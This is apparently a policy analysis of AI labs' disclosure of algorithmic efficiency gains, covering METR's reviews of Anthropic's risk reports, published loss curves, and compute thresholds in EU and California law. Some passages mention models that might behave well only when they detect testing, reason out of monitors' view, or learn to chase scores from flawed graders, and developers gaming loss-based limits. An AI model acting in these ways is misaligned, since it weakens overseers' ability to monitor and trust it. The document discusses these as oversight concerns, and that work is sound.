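The same reason is much weaker for a difference that Brinsa describes between two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI of less than 2x. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. A competitor can't use that number to build anything. It might learn a little about Anthropic's pace, but Anthropic had already given a rough idea of that in the public version, and had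 stated it there with more certainty than it had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public documents can see this disagreement, the rough size of the speedup, and METR's uncertainty about it, but don't have enough information to decide who is right.

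An earlier case shows why even secret access is useful. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR discovered that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. In November, by contrast, METR could at least tell readers where the missing evidence mattered.

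An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR criticized Anthropic both times, which is some evidence that it wasn't lenient, but readers can't rule out that it softened a criticism whose original version they never saw. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

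*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, information that companies usually keep private. This loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, is the models' average error on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. He acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

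*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between must have come almost entirely from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sharp bend is an artifact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small.

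Pachocki proposed common limits on loss and other measurements. He predicts further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, in a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He says developers should reach certain milestones before crossing a limit, such as building a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. There may not be much time to agree on a limit. OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

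Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve. The table shows some points from that curve, as 机器之心 reports them, with each model's AECI score.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
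| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Anthropic had already reached nearly the same loss in August with an unreleased model, so anyone who followed only the released models would have learned of its pretraining progress late.

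### From a loss curve to a multiplier

The scaling law explains why a company can publish its loss without giving away its methods. With A for the combined multiplier and C for the training compute, it becomes

L = E + k × (A × C)^(−a)

Only the product A × C affects the loss, so a reader of the chart can't tell a doubling of compute from a 2x multiplier. The reader also can't tell whether a 2x gain came from one idea or four small ones, or whether those ideas concerned attention, experts, the optimizer or the training text.

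For the same reason, outsiders can't calculate the size of a multiplier from the curve. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.237 with Fable 5.2 to 0.225 with the unreleased November model. If the exponent a is 0.05 and the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is zero, that drop is equivalent to 2.8x effective compute. If the floor is 0.1, it is equivalent to 6.3x. With an exponent of 0.15, those figures become 1.4x and 1.8x. Anthropic presumably knows its own exponent and floor, but a reader of the chart has to guess them. Even a reader who guessed correctly would still have to divide by the growth in training compute to get the multiplier, and the chart doesn't include that growth.

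Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would let readers separate A from C and estimate the multiplier, which may be why neither company published it. Kaplan and McCandlish did disclose that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives an upper limit for C. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

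Comparing the two companies' curves is harder still. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes are comparable, because each company uses its own test text and units. Part of the problem, Davidmanheim explains, is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so the second looks far better although it isn't. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens fixes this, and OpenAI's staff quickly replied that the adjustment is easy.

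Differences in test text are harder to adjust for. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so if it trains a model on more code, that loss may fall much further than loss on other text. Readers could then mistake a change in the mix of training data for a better architecture.

Publishing a curve also gives rivals a hint, even though it doesn't reveal the methods behind it. They now know that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026. A company that had been moving its researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning has a reason to reconsider, just as everyone learned from the release of o1 that training models to reason was worth trying.

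### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a bad basis for a limit. His first objection, according to 机器之心, concerns reinforcement learning. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (0.876) but allowed OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o3 (0.902). Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but 3.7 scored more than 10 points higher.

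He also objects that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal, without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To look worse on a broad index of ability, though, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that a developer could easily sabotage its loss, but that most other measures are even easier to game.

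His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the automatically graded tasks on which a model practices. A grading mistake in just one can teach the model to chase scores. Kaplan compared four recent models that had similar training after pretraining. On an automated test of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

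This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting tests, so it may have behaved well only because it was being tested. Kaplan also accepts that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read, which was OpenAI's main worry. But his objection about reinforcement learning is hard to answer because it rests on OpenAI's own numbers.

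Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and combine it with an index of general ability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI itself. Stein-Perlman dislikes any limit that applies only to finished models, since a company can keep collecting multipliers while it waits. He expects the pause to end abruptly if another country then steals them.

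### How multipliers weaken compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly regulated by compute, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act counts cumulative compute, including the pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning listed in its introductory text. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

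Neither the EU's list nor California's mentions the experiments a developer ran to find its methods. A company could therefore use 10²⁷ FLOP to discover a 10x multiplier, then use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as good as one trained with older methods on 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That model would fall below California's threshold.

The table gives the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the sixfold yearly gain Epoch AI estimated, a developer would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now.

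| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |

The bottom row is closest to how quickly followers have caught up with older models, partly by training on stronger models' answers. It matters most to a government that wants to know when many companies will be able to build something.

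Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the American threshold should fall to 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the gains would offset that reduction in about 15 months. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single model.

A low threshold has the opposite drawback, since it covers too many models as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run, few enough for a regulator to manage. But a moving threshold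 is still based only on FLOP, so a small run with a large secret multiplier would fall below it.

Treaties that rely on monitoring chips have the same weakness. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the number needed for the same result to about 5,400, and a second sixfold gain cuts it to about 900. Inspectors would find 900 chips much harder to detect than 32,000. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, whose supporters reasoned that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That works only until the best published methods can produce a dangerous model on an unmonitored cluster.

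The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve. To do either well, its officials need to know roughly how large current multipliers are. California's law is less flexible, requiring developers to publish a report for each new model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company covered by the law because of one large model could therefore not have to report on a smaller one that was just as capable.

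The two laws also protect secrets in different ways. The EU requires developers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and compute, and to give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. Officials have to keep trade secrets confidential. California requires developers to publish safety documents, which don't have to describe the architecture. Developers may redact trade secrets from them, but they have to say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. This is similar to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that California's law doesn't require an outside evaluator to read what the company removed.

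### Four kinds of partial disclosure

Companies and governments have tried or proposed several compromises between publishing a multiplier and hiding it completely.

| Arrangement | What comes out | Who sees it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for evaluators | Internal metrics and, if the company allows it, methods | A few evaluators, while the public gets their conclusions | The evaluators |
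| Publishing effects without methods | Loss, index scores, share of compute used for research | Everyone, including rivals | Nobody outside, unless an evaluator repeats the measurement |
| Delayed publication | The method itself | Everyone, months later | Anyone with enough compute |
| Disclosure to regulators only | Architecture, training methods, compute | Officials | Officials, if they have the expertise and the chips |

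Each person who learns a secret adds some risk of a leak. Suppose again that 20 employees know a multiplier and each has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking it. Adding five evaluators who are just as likely to leak lowers the chance that it stays secret for the year from 67 to 60 percent, and adding 20 officials instead lowers that chance to 45 percent. But many checks don't require knowing the multiplier. For example, METR could judge Anthropic's overall pace from scores, dates and compute records.

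An evaluator could also measure the total multiplier without seeing the architecture. It would choose text written after the model's training ended, have the company run the base model on it, and record only the loss per byte. It would get the training compute from the logs. Comparing the loss and compute with a published recipe's scaling curve would give the company's combined multiplier over that recipe. Because the evaluator picks new text, the company can't choose a flattering test or train on it. A company under a limit could still worsen its model's loss on purpose, so the evaluator would also need to check the finished model's abilities. METR's assessment didn't include such a test because METR never ran the unreleased models.

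Delayed publication gives outsiders the best chance to verify a method, but it helps least with oversight. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is short enough for other scientists to benefit. But a regulator who waits a year for a paper will read about methods the company has since improved sixfold.

Regulators can demand documents that a voluntary evaluator can only request, and a company can't stop cooperating with them after an unfavorable report. But they have difficulty testing what they receive. An agency with a few hundred chips could confirm that a design works in a small model, but not that a method starts to help at 10²⁵ FLOP. The agency would also hold several companies' secrets, so its files would be a better target for spies than any single company's.

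Anthropic has started to combine some of these approaches. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it proposed three public measurements: how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. All three describe effects or resources, so rivals can't copy a training method from them. The third would show how much compute is used to search for multipliers, which the legal thresholds miss.

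Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measurements. OpenAI has committed to embedded evaluators too, according to 机器之心. Using several organizations would help address METR's complaint about trust. If two teams saw the same hidden evidence and separately estimated the speedup at 1.3x and 3x, readers would learn how much the answer depended on judgment, even if Anthropic redacted every chart.
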